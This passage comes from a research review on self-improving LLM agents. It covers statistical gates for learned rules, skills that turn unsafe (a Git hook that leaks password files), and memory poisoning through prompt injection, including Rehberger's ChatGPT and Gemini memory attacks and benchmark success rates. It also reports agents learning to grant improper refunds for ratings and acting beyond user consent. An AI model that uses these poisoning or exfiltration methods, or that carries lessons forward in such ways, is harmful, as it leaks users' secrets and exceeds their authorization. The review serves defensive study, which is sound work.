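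If a rule has enough gain but fails another limit, FGSE can narrow the rule's precondition once, looking for a condition that keeps the probes where the rule did well and excludes those where it failed. Under one candidate rule, the agent edited the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. The rule gained 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 falsification probes, because it also applied when the user wanted a second event or only a different reminder. The narrower version required exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. The gain fell to 7.6 points, but the rule no longer failed any probes, so FGSE adopted it.

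FGSE builds new probes for the narrower version. A model can nearly always find some condition that excludes three particular failures, so reusing the old probes would mostly test whether it had found one.

### What the gate accepted

In one run, FGSE adopted 104 of 380 candidate rules. Another 101 had enough gain but failed the other limits, so a gate based only on gain would have adopted them too. Those 101 failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes, and their average regression damage was 4.85%, compared with 0.6% for the adopted rules.

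The contrast is partly built in, because FGSE rejected these rules based on their results on the same probes. Testing both groups on new probes would be a fairer comparison. Tang and colleagues also don't report how many rejected rules would have helped in later use. This matters because the safeguards in EvoPathBench reduced harm mainly by accepting fewer updates.

The best evidence for each part of the gate comes from removing that part. In the table, WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites, and a harmful rule is one FGSE adopted that lowered performance on held-out tasks.

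| Version | WebArena tasks solved | Falsification failures | Harmful rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FGSE | 39.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| No target probes | 36.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| No falsification probes | 37.4% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| No regression probes | 38.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing | 37.1% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 35.6% | 16.7% | 11.3% |
| A language model judges instead of the verifier | 36.7% | 13.8% | 9.4% |

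The four-part format made the largest difference to task success, which fits the pilot study's finding about vague lessons. Narrowing had little effect on harm but added 2.7 points on WebArena, so its main benefit was probably to keep useful rules that FGSE would otherwise have rejected. The row for falsification probes may exaggerate their effect, because the version without them seems to have lacked the other probes too. The appendix describes it as accepting any rule that improved the original episode.

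FGSE's lead over other systems is harder to interpret because many of them ran on different models. FGSE scored highest on WebArena, 39.8%, with DeepSeek-V3.1, while the strongest competitor scored 36.7% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, FGSE scored 39.2%, so its lead on the same model was 2.5 points. A GPT-4o agent with no stored rules scored 18.1%, 21 points below FGSE, but removing any one part of FGSE lowered its score by at most 4.2 points. Much of the 21-point difference may therefore come from something other than the gate.

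### How much sixteen clean probes prove

One failure in 16 is 6.25%, over the 5% limit, so a single failure is enough to reject a rule, and no adopted rule should have any failures. Yet Tang and colleagues report an average failure rate of 1.28% among the 104 adopted rules, and they don't explain how that is possible with these settings.

Even a clean record leaves a lot of room for doubt. If a rule's true failure rate is q, the chance that it passes n independent probes without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the q that makes this chance equal to 5%:

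q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a candidate rule passes 16 independent probes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 17%. To lower that bound to 5%, the agent needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 probes without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 16 probes | Chance of passing 59 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 55% |
| 5% | 44% | 5% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.2% |
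| 20% | 3% | Almost 0 |

The 16-probe gate stops most rules that fail 20% of the time, but it lets through nearly one in five of those that fail 10% of the time. Using 59 probes fixes this but rejects almost half of the rules that fail only 1% of the time. The agent could instead run 93 probes and allow one failure. That gives the same 5% bound, and a rule with a 1% failure rate would pass about 76% of the time.

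Tang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a stricter gate, which applies the limits to confidence bounds instead of the measured figures. If a rule passes, its true gain, failure rate and damage all meet the limits with a chosen probability. For a rule with no failures, the upper bound q on the failure rate comes from

−ln(1 − q) = ln((n + 1)k / α) / n

where k is the number of candidates and α is the chance of error allowed for this statistic. Take three candidates, FGSE's default maximum per episode, and split a 5% chance of error equally among the three statistics. Sixteen clean probes then give a bound of 39%, and bringing it down to 5% takes 206.

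This is much more than 59, partly because the guarantee has to hold for all three candidates and all three statistics at once, and partly because the proof uses a loose inequality. An exact calculation with the same allowances would give 102 probes.

The other two bounds are more demanding still. Meeting the 1% limit on damage would take about 1,375 regression probes, even for a rule that never did any damage. With eight target probes, the margin of error on the gain is larger than the largest possible gain, so no rule could pass. The experiments used the measured figures rather than these bounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results.

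These calculations all treat the probes as a random sample of the tasks the rule will apply to. FGSE deliberately picks difficult probes, and with a budget of eight, this caught about twice as many bad rules as random selection. A rule that fails 17% of such probes may fail much less often in ordinary use. But the probes come from old tasks, variations on the original episode, and a model's suggestions. If none of these includes a server that needs its cache to stay online, passing every probe doesn't show what the cache rule would do there.

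An agent's inconsistency can also make a harmless rule look harmful. Lee and colleagues' agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved when it just ran them again. At that rate, an agent that ran each of 16 regression probes once would fail at least one about 80% of the time, even if the rule had no effect.

A useless rule can appear to help on target probes by chance. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of solving each of eight probes, with or without the rule. One extra success is a gain of 12.5 points, far above the 3% limit, and a useless rule would get at least one extra success about 40% of the time. Repeating each probe reduces both kinds of error. In repeated runs, a typical adopted rule had the same direction of effect more than 90% of the time, while many rejected rules switched between helping and hurting.

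### Tests that need fewer runs

Some systems test much less. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites a skill after a failure, generates one test case, and has a model judge the result. If the new version fails, the agent goes back to the old one. By the formula above, passing one test is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. A single test will catch an edit that breaks the skill completely, but not much else.

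Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Pro*, avoid new runs altogether by scoring a revised skill on old logs. Their method borrows from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far an agent's behavior can change in one update. For each action aₜ that the agent took in situation sₜ, they ask how much more or less likely the model would have been to take it with the new skill:

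ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ, new skill) / π(aₜ | sₜ, old skill)

They also calculate an advantage Aₜ, which is the reward the agent collected from that point on, minus a running average. The skill's score is the average over the logs of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

Suppose an action that turned out well has a probability of 20% under the old skill and 30% under the new one. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the score. The clip function limits the ratio to a narrow range around 1, so drastically changing the agent's behavior can't raise a candidate's score without limit. Skill-Pro scores several candidates and adopts the best one if its score is above zero.

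About 59% of candidates passed. On Mastermind, a code-guessing game, the full system earned an average return of 0.606, compared with 0.453 when it added every candidate to the library unchecked. An agent that never revised its initial skills earned 0.482, which was better than learning without checks. The rules in EvoPathBench that needed only one episode had the same problem.

The formula doesn't imply that a new skill with a positive score should outperform the old one, although Mi and colleagues interpret the score that way. If the two skills are identical, every ratio is 1 and the score is the average advantage, which is positive whenever the logged games went better than the running average. A fairer test would require the candidate to score higher than the old skill on the same logs.

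The method also can't evaluate an action the agent never took. If the revised cache rule adds a step that deletes the wrong folder, and no earlier run included that step, the logs contain no evidence of the damage. The score is better suited to choosing which candidates to test in a real trial.

### When no program can check the result

FGSE needs a verifier, so it excludes any task that a program can't score consistently. It can test a rule about booking flights, because a program can check whether the booking is in the database, but it can't test a rule like "open with the main concern when you write to clients." Many of the rules people want are of the second kind.

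One substitute is a language model that judges the results. In FGSE's experiments, using such a judge raised the share of harmful rules from 3.6% to 9.4%, almost as high as in the version without falsification probes. The version with the judge also solved slightly fewer WebArena tasks than the version without probes. The judge was a model from 2025 or earlier, so a current one might do better. But a judge can miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the rule, particularly if both use the same model.

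Results from different kinds of task also suggest that good verifiers matter. About 2–3% of updates were harmful on short programming problems and mathematics, where unit tests or exact answers can check the result, compared with 12–13% on tests of long-term memory, though these tasks differ in other ways too. Most of the rates are above the overall figure of 3.6%, and Tang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

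A verifier can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the agent tests the rule "skip the tests when deploying" with a program that checks whether the site is online. The rule would probably pass every probe, since most releases without tests do go online, and it would look like an improvement if the score included speed. The program would have to check whether the site's features still work, which is the job of the tests that the rule skips. (Screening for rules that succeed by unsafe means is a separate problem.)

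When no verifier exists, an agent can sometimes test part of a rule. A program can't tell whether the rule about client emails made the client happier, but it can check that the agent doesn't apply the rule when the user writes to a colleague. That would catch some errors of scope, but it wouldn't show whether the rule is good advice.

### Passing in one setting and failing in another

A rule can pass a sound test in one professional role and still fail in another. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* with AFTER, a benchmark of 382 workplace tasks covering six roles and 22 skills. The same skill can serve different purposes in different roles. For example, a project manager may use the PDF skill to summarize a report for executives, while a data scientist may use it to extract data.

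Revising the PDF skill using project managers' tasks improved results on other project management tasks by 11.7 points. Revising it using data science tasks improved results there by 6.2 points. But using either version in the other role lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

In the researchers' software, a revised skill replaces the old one only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by a preset margin. If those tasks all come from project management, this check can't detect the loss in data science. FGSE's regression probes have the same limitation because they come from tasks the agent has already solved, and an agent that has worked only for project managers has solved no data science tasks.

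AFTER also shows how misleading it is to test a skill on the task it came from, as Voyager does. Five systems each revised skills for PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations after seeing only one task. EvoSkill raised its score by 14.9 points on the tasks it learned from but lowered it by 2.7 points on held-out tasks. MemP gained 13.9 points on the tasks it learned from but only 2.5 on held-out ones.

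Learning from five tasks instead of one helped some systems a lot. The change in score on held-out tasks went from −1.4 to +18.0 points for Hermes and from +0.4 to +8.3 for Codex, while the other three systems ended up between −3.9 and +2.0. In a second experiment, all four ways of revising the presentation and spreadsheet skills did better with more varied tasks, but each had only three held-out tasks.

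Variety also helps when a skill has to work for several models. Skills that Belikova and colleagues developed from several models' logs reached 73.1% accuracy across models, while those based on a single model's logs reached 36.0% to 59.4%. Weaker models' logs produced more transferable skills than stronger models' logs, perhaps because they contained more mistakes to learn from. Products often switch to a new model, and a rule that passed testing with the old one may have been compensating for a weakness the new one doesn't have.

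*Memento-Skills* reports a milder failure on GAIA, a set of varied questions for AI assistants. Most of the skills its agent refined in training were never used in the test, because no test question was similar enough. A gate can stop a rule from doing harm, but a rule that passes may still go unused if its situation doesn't come up again.

### Whether a test is worth its cost

Running 40 probes with and without a rule takes 80 attempts, not counting any repeats or narrowing. Reusing earlier results for the agent without the rule could avoid up to 40 of those attempts. Tang and colleagues made about 555,000 model calls and 841,000 verifier calls for the experiments they report.

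A test can still pay for itself if the agent will use the rule often. In one AFTER task, about detecting delays in a data stream, a revised skill cut the cost of running Claude from $0.388 to $0.150 per attempt. Testing each version 40 times would cost about $21.50, which the agent would recover after 91 uses. If it adopts only 104 of every 380 candidates, as FGSE did, the savings from each adopted rule must also cover the tests of rejected ones, which takes about 330 uses. Not every rule saves money. Across three tasks and two agents, revised skills used fewer tokens in five of the six combinations but 42% more in the sixth.

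Because a single failure rejects a rule under FGSE's limits, an agent can save money by stopping at the first one. A rule that fails 22.8% of its falsification probes would reach its first failure after about four, on average. But the agent then knows of only one failure, which is too little to decide how to narrow the rule. It makes sense to stop early if the rule offers little gain and to finish the test if it offers a lot.

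The cache rule doesn't justify a full test. Eighty deployments at ten minutes each would take more than 13 hours, and the mistake they would guard against wastes two minutes. Putting the old files back and deploying once more takes ten minutes, and comparing the dates on the files takes a few seconds.

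## Successful procedures that are unsafe to repeat

Some procedures meet every criterion for usefulness but still shouldn't become rules. For example, if an agent deploys a release without running the tests and nothing goes wrong, it may save the commands it ran as a faster way to deploy.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) introduced the term misevolution for cases where an agent becomes harmful by learning from its own experience, even if nobody attacks it. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, with a safety test every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Logs from rounds 50 to 60 showed that it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, a rule that a gate based on customer ratings would have approved.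 This was a single simulation with ten test queries, but it clearly shows one episode becoming a standing rule.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models hand-written histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. On average, the models took an action against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the histories. Telling them to treat the histories as references and decide for themselves lowered the rate to 51.4%.

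### How an unsafe success becomes a skill

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied the same problem in saved skills and called it skill misevolution. In their main example, a user asks the coding agent Claude Code for a Git hook, which is a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically at certain moments. The hook should send the computer's local environment files, which often contain passwords and access keys, to a team address. The user also asks the agent to save the hook as the standard convention. The harm then takes three steps:

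1. **Writing.** A learning method called AutoSkill turns the log of the task into a reusable skill for "config-sync" hooks.
2. **Retrieval.** Many tasks later, in a new session, a user asks for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project, and the agent loads the skill.
3. **Execution.** The agent follows the skill and writes a hook that sends the environment files to the outside address.

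Without the skill, the agent responded to the second request with a script that copied some local templates and sent nothing. With the skill, it did everything the user had asked but also leaked the files, so the task would count as a success if scored only on usefulness.

The first request might have been legitimate if the address belonged to the team, but the second user never agreed to send those files anywhere.

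### How often agents carried the harm forward

Mao and colleagues built a test environment, SkillMisevo-Gym, that erases everything between tasks except the skill library, so that they could trace harm to the skills. Their benchmark has 525 tasks, divided into 25 "episodes" of 21. In each episode, an agent goes through three rounds of three malicious tasks followed by three related harmless ones. The learning method updates the library after every three tasks. The episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session, where the library no longer changes. When they built the benchmark, the researchers checked that an agent without learned skills did no harm on the harmless tasks.

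The sequences cover three ways for a skill to go wrong.

| Failure route | What the malicious tasks teach | What happens on a harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading label | A procedure called "monitoring" or "setup" includes a harmful step | The user asks for ordinary monitoring and gets the harmful step too |
| Lost boundary | An automation, such as file syncing, handles sensitive data or an unverified address | The skill keeps the automation but not the limits on what it may send, or where |
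| Harmful chain | Collect data, process it, and send it out | The user needs only a local part of the chain, but the skill supplies the rest |

They tested four agents with five learning methods each, plus one agent's built-in method, for 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. The method EvoSkill led to harm on 25–31% of new-session tasks, depending on the agent, while SkillsVote led to harm on 2 of 75 tasks with the agent OpenClaw, and SkillOpt led to no harm with any agent.

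Learning made the agents better at the harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it made them complete more of the malicious tasks in 17. Anyone who chose a learning method by usefulness alone would miss this increase.

The way the experiment scored malicious tasks explains the EvoSkill result, but not the Git hook. EvoSkill writes skills only after failures, and the experiment counted a malicious task as a failure when the agent did not do the harm, so EvoSkill treated refusals as problems to fix. SkillsVote learns from successes, and the experiment counted completed harm as a success. Real feedback could have the same flaw, since a user who asks for something harmful will probably be satisfied when the agent does it. But a learning system that received a separate safety signal might do better than these figures suggest.

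The three-step account also doesn't explain all of the harm. With EvoSkill on OpenClaw, the agent did harm on 21 of the 75 new-session tasks but retrieved a skill labeled unsafe on only 19. So on at least two tasks, the agent did harm without retrieving any skill that the judge had labeled unsafe.

### Whether the benchmark exaggerates the risk

Half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, far more than most users would submit. The researchers also used an automated attacker to find patterns that reliably produced the failure, and built the benchmark around them. The result of 15 out of 21 therefore shows that many designs are vulnerable, but not how often the failure happens in ordinary work. All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which completed 44–65% of the malicious tasks before learning anything. A model that refused more of them would have fewer unsafe successes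 to save.

Mao and colleagues varied the number of malicious tasks in only two combinations. Harm in the new session averaged 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three, and 41.3% after nine. Mixing harmless and malicious tasks in the same update made little difference. A few malicious tasks may therefore be enough to increase harm, although half the learning tasks were malicious even in the sequences that produced the mixed updates.

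These figures are noisy. The 16.0% is strange because the agents had not yet learned any skills, and agents without skills did almost no harm in the main experiment. Also, with the same schedule, Claude Code with AutoSkill did harm on 16.0% of new-session tasks in the main experiment but 34.7% in this one.

When the researchers replaced all the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. So harmless experience rarely led the agents to cause harm when given harmless requests, though it can still make agents more willing to carry out harmful requests.

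*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes agents that learned only from harmless tasks and were then given harmful requests. On a set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the learned experience with extra instructions of the same length, the share was 38%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. They attribute the increase to the content of the experience, which shows how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop. Saving refusals too made the agents safer, but they began to refuse harmless requests.

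A later experiment found the same pattern with skills. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, tested five models on three benchmarks. On average, harmless skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 points and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent acted unsafely by the same amount. One agent refused to microwave a cellphone when it had no skills. When given general instructions for handling household objects, it recognized the danger but turned the microwave on anyway. Skills written by experts had a similar effect.

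The form of the experience also mattered. An agent using Qwen3-30B, one of the models tested, took unsafe actions on 86.7% of harmful household requests when it had a skill, and on 70.7% when it had the original log the skill came from. Although the skill and the log also differ in length and wording, the result is consistent with the earlier evidence that models consider records but follow instructions.

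A gate that reads the Git-hook skill can find a step to remove, but the household skill has no such step because the harm comes from the later request.

### Permission given once

A system that extracts preferences from the user's words should reject "skip the tests this time" as a lasting rule. But a system that learns procedures from the log may record only that the agent disabled the tests and the deployment succeeded. It can then add disabling the tests as a step in the deployment skill, even though the first system correctly left the permission out.

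Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion." A successful run is evidence that a procedure works, but not that the agent may use it again elsewhere. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a benchmark for one way this distinction can be lost. Each test compares two versions of a memory that state the same thing, but only one keeps the condition attached to its source. For example, one version might be "Deploy without running the tests" and the other "the user allowed one deployment without tests."

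Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose storing permission separately from anything the agent learns. When a user grants permission, the system fixes a ceiling B, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. At time t, the agent may propose a set of permissions Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ, perhaps because a new skill needs them. The system allows only

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

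which is the part of the proposal that lies within the ceiling. Suppose B covers editing files and deploying to a test server. If the agent learns a skill that deploys to the public site, the system removes that permission, however often the skill has worked. Only the user can raise the ceiling. The grant also lists the kinds of change it can survive, such as a new skill or a new tool, and any other change suspends it.

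Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling if a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly identifies the action's effects, but they don't test this in a working system. The ceiling also has to be narrow enough to help, since one that allows sending files to any address wouldn't stop the Git-hook skill. For one-time permissions, the ceiling should also expire. *Lingering Authority* (2026) does this for coding agents by withdrawing temporary access to a file when the part of the task that needed it ends.

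Having a model infer what a permission covers is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. One action it should block closely resembles the deployment example: after a deployment fails a check, the agent tries again with a flag that skips verification. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action, although, as Anthropic writes, "one approval isn't a pattern." A model that turns logs into skills has to make the same judgment and may see less of the conversation.

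### SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, works with any method that writes skills. It acts both when the method writes a skill and when the agent uses one.

1. **Review.** A critic model reads the proposed skill along with its history, including its origin, earlier versions and past results. It gives the skill a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages. The history lets it notice, for example, that a revision has dropped a check.
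2. **Delete or narrow.** A second model can remove the marked passages or limit a rule that is too general, but it can't add anything. The edited skill replaces the original only if it still loads and the critic gives it a lower risk score. The system tries this at most twice.
3. **Rank.** When the agent looks for skills, the system favors those with high estimated usefulness and low risk. If the library grows beyond 32 skills, it drops the one with the lowest usefulness minus risk.
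4. **Retire.** After a harmful task, the system counts the harm against every skill the agent had retrieved. It retires a skill after two such tasks, or if its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills that turn out not to be useful.

For the Git hook, the second model could delete the step that sends the files and keep the rest. For the deployment skill, the best edit might be to replace "skip the tests" with "ask whether to skip the tests", but SafeEvolve forbids adding requests for approval. Deleting "skip the tests" would work only if the remaining procedure runs the tests by default.

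The first two steps also can't block a skill. If the edits fail, SafeEvolve adds the original skill to the library with the critic's findings attached. It can let a skill do harm twice before retiring it, which is too late if the skill sends out passwords. By contrast, *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) describes a system that rejects an update for a critical violation, such as an exposed password, and still calls for human review before anyone uses the skill outside a test environment.

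Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The table gives the averages for the new session. SecureClaw is a set of fixed security rules for OpenClaw. The usefulness-only version manages the library without safety information. SafeEvolve-UP keeps an edited skill only if it still works on a small set of harmless tasks, and it retires skills more gradually.

| Version | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Did harm | Completed the harmless task |
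|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced harm by about four fifths, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks also fell by 12.7 points. The paper's summary reports a loss of usefulness of at most 0.4 points, which is correct only for the tasks during learning. SafeEvolve-UP avoided most of the loss in the new session. SecureClaw prevented harm about as well as SafeEvolve, differing by one task in 150, and its agents completed many more harmless tasks. SafeEvolve's clear advantage is that its agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter more in products without SecureClaw's rules.

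The average for the usefulness-only version combines two opposite results. With EvoSkill, harm fell from 28.0% to zero. With AutoSkill, it rose from 14.7% to 16.0%, even though the agent completed more harmless tasks than under any other version. Judging skills by usefulness can expose a harmful skill that also works poorly, but AutoSkill's unsafe skills often worked well.

Retiring skills seems to cause much of the drop in completed harmless tasks. Without retirement for harm, the agent completed 60.7% of these tasks instead of 40.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%. One likely reason is that SafeEvolve counts a harmful task against every skill the agent retrieved for it, so it retires useful skills along with the one at fault. Retirement looks more worthwhile with AutoSkill alone, where harm rose from 6.7% to 10.7% without retirement.

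### What a model judge can miss

Mao and colleagues used models to judge which skills were unsafe and which tasks had ended in harm, then compared these judgments with the majority view of three people. The models agreed with the majority on 93.3% of 450 completed tasks, about as often as the people agreed with each other. The models also agreed with the majority on 91 of 100 skills, but missed 5 of the 40 unsafe ones.

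Those errors are small enough for comparing learning methods, but a gate that missed one unsafe skill in eight would be risky when a single skill can leak a password. Most methods' unsafe skills were also hard to spot, averaging about 4 out of 5 for stealth, which means only a reviewer focused on security would question the step. Someone who planted a disguised step in outside text could make it even harder to spot.

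Checking each action in light of the current request can catch some of what a review of the skill misses. Zhang and colleagues had a model review every tool call before it ran and stop the task if the call looked unsafe. With Qwen3-30B, this lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 30.7% to 6.9% on harmful requests involving online services and other tools, and from 66.2% to 20.0% on longer computer tasks. It also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points, though the agent still did better than without skills or checks. On harmful household requests, the agent with the check still took an unsafe action 44.0% of the time when it had skills, compared with 38.7% when it had none.

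## Instructions planted by outside content

The web page in the deployment example contained an instruction for readers to send their logs to an outside address. An agent that complies has fallen for prompt injection, which is text in a document, web page or tool result that someone wrote to make an agent obey it. If the agent has no persistent memory, the damage ends with the session.

If an agent has memory, a page with planted instructions has to work only once. At the end of the session, the model may note that the user sends deployment logs to an address from the page, and in later sessions this note looks just like a preference the user stated. By then the page may be gone, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. This attack, called memory poisoning, starts with someone the agent doesn't work for, unlike the unsafe skills that agents learn from their users' own tasks.

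In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways outside text can get into an agent's memory. The agent may save the text because it contains a command to do so, or because the agent has a general policy of keeping useful information. The text may also survive when the software condenses a long conversation, or become a step in a skill the agent writes after finishing a task. Only the first way requires the text to contain a command to save it.

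### The first public demonstrations

The security researcher Johann Rehberger published early demonstrations on his blog, Embrace The Red. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024), he showed that a shared document or an image could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user, and that a planted instruction could delete real ones. Web pages worked too, but less reliably. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice that users could click to see what had changed. Rehberger reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

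He then combined planted memories with a known way of leaking data through images. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page planted a memory that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server in every later conversation. OpenAI fixed the leak in September 2024, but web pages and documents could still plant memories.

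Google's Gemini normally would not save memories while processing an untrusted document. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got around this by making the save depend on an ordinary reply from the user later in the chat, which Gemini treated as a request. He reported this in December 2024, and it became public in February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, and Rehberger's post mentions no fix. The news site Techzine reported that when the same trick had earlier leaked data, Google restricted how Gemini displayed links but did not address the trick itself.

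The security company Radware later bypassed ChatGPT's protections and planted lasting instructions in its memory, according to SecurityWeek's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

### Writing, retrieval and use

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To do lasting harm, a planted memory has to be saved, be retrieved in a later session, and change what the agent does. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these three stages separately for what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory lies dormant until a related request comes up.

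The researchers made 700 pairs, each matching a realistic document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory to plant. In 500 pairs, the memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk, and in the other 200 it was about actions, such as which tools to use. One model repeatedly revised the planted text, using another model's feedback, until it worked across many documents. The researchers then tested whether the assistant retrieved and used the false memory in new sessions that did not contain the document.

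The table gives the results for three of the six models, in percent. The last two columns cover requests related to the planted memory.

| Model and type of memory | Written | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, conversation | 99.8 | 92 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, actions | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversation | 88.6 | 90 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, actions | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
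| Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversation | 64.2 | 91 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, actions | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

The 99.8% is for an optimized attack. A simpler attack from earlier work planted a memory only 4.2% of the time in GPT-5.5, but 79.0% of the time in DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even the optimized attack changed GPT-5.5's conversation in only about half of the later sessions on a related topic (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50). Across all six models, Pulipaka and colleagues put the success rate for the whole chain at 41–74% for conversation and 3–66% for actions. When the later request was unrelated to the planted memory, the rate was 5% or less.

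Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack mainly when writing to memory. It rarely saved a planted instruction about actions, but when the researchers put one into its memory, it usually retrieved the instruction and then followed it 60% of the time. A model that rarely saves planted instructions may therefore still follow those already in its memory.

The software around the model also affects how many planted memories it saves. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when it ran in a setup modeled on Claude's or Gemini's, and a separate memory manager lowered its rate for conversation from 99.8% to 75.0%. All six models have since been superseded, so these figures are better evidence of weak points in memory systems than of the exact risk from current products.

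*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over longer periods. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, sees the planted text once, in a tool result during the first task, and then continues with ordinary tasks. The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one area of work, with planted text that the researchers had optimized for each memory system.

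| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% |

Graphiti always stored some version of the planted text, but the text affected fewer tasks with Graphiti than with the other memory systems. Graphiti keeps a fairly complete record of each session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, which often omit the instruction. Without optimization, the planted text affected 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system.

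An agent can ignore an instruction on first reading but still save it. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the optimized text immediately in 4% of sequences, but obeyed it at least once later in 30%. A standard prompt-injection test, which covers only the session where the text appears, would have missed most of these cases.

Planted text also spreads when an agent acts on a poisoned memory and saves a record of the action that includes the instruction. With A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained planted text included at least one entry that the system had written or changed after the original attack. This resembles the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe, except that an attacker supplied the first error.

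The effect was much weaker when the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and then mixed tasks from all four areas. The planted text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, the agent obeyed at least once in 45% of the sequences, and an instruction to send out a password only has to be obeyed once to do harm.

Dash and colleagues found a similar contrast between two complete agents, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Across the types of attack they tested, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases and acted on it in 17% of those. Hermes saved it in 67% and acted on it in 65%. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. These features help Hermes remember its user better, but they also make it easier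 to poison.

### What filters miss

The obvious safeguard is a filter for planted instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection filters on 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. The best one, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless examples. It caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory poisoning barely changed the best detection rate.

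Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one document in a thousand contains planted text. Out of 10,000 documents, PromptArmor would catch about seven of the ten with planted text and also flag about 100 clean ones. A user who had to review every warning would soon expect them all to be false.

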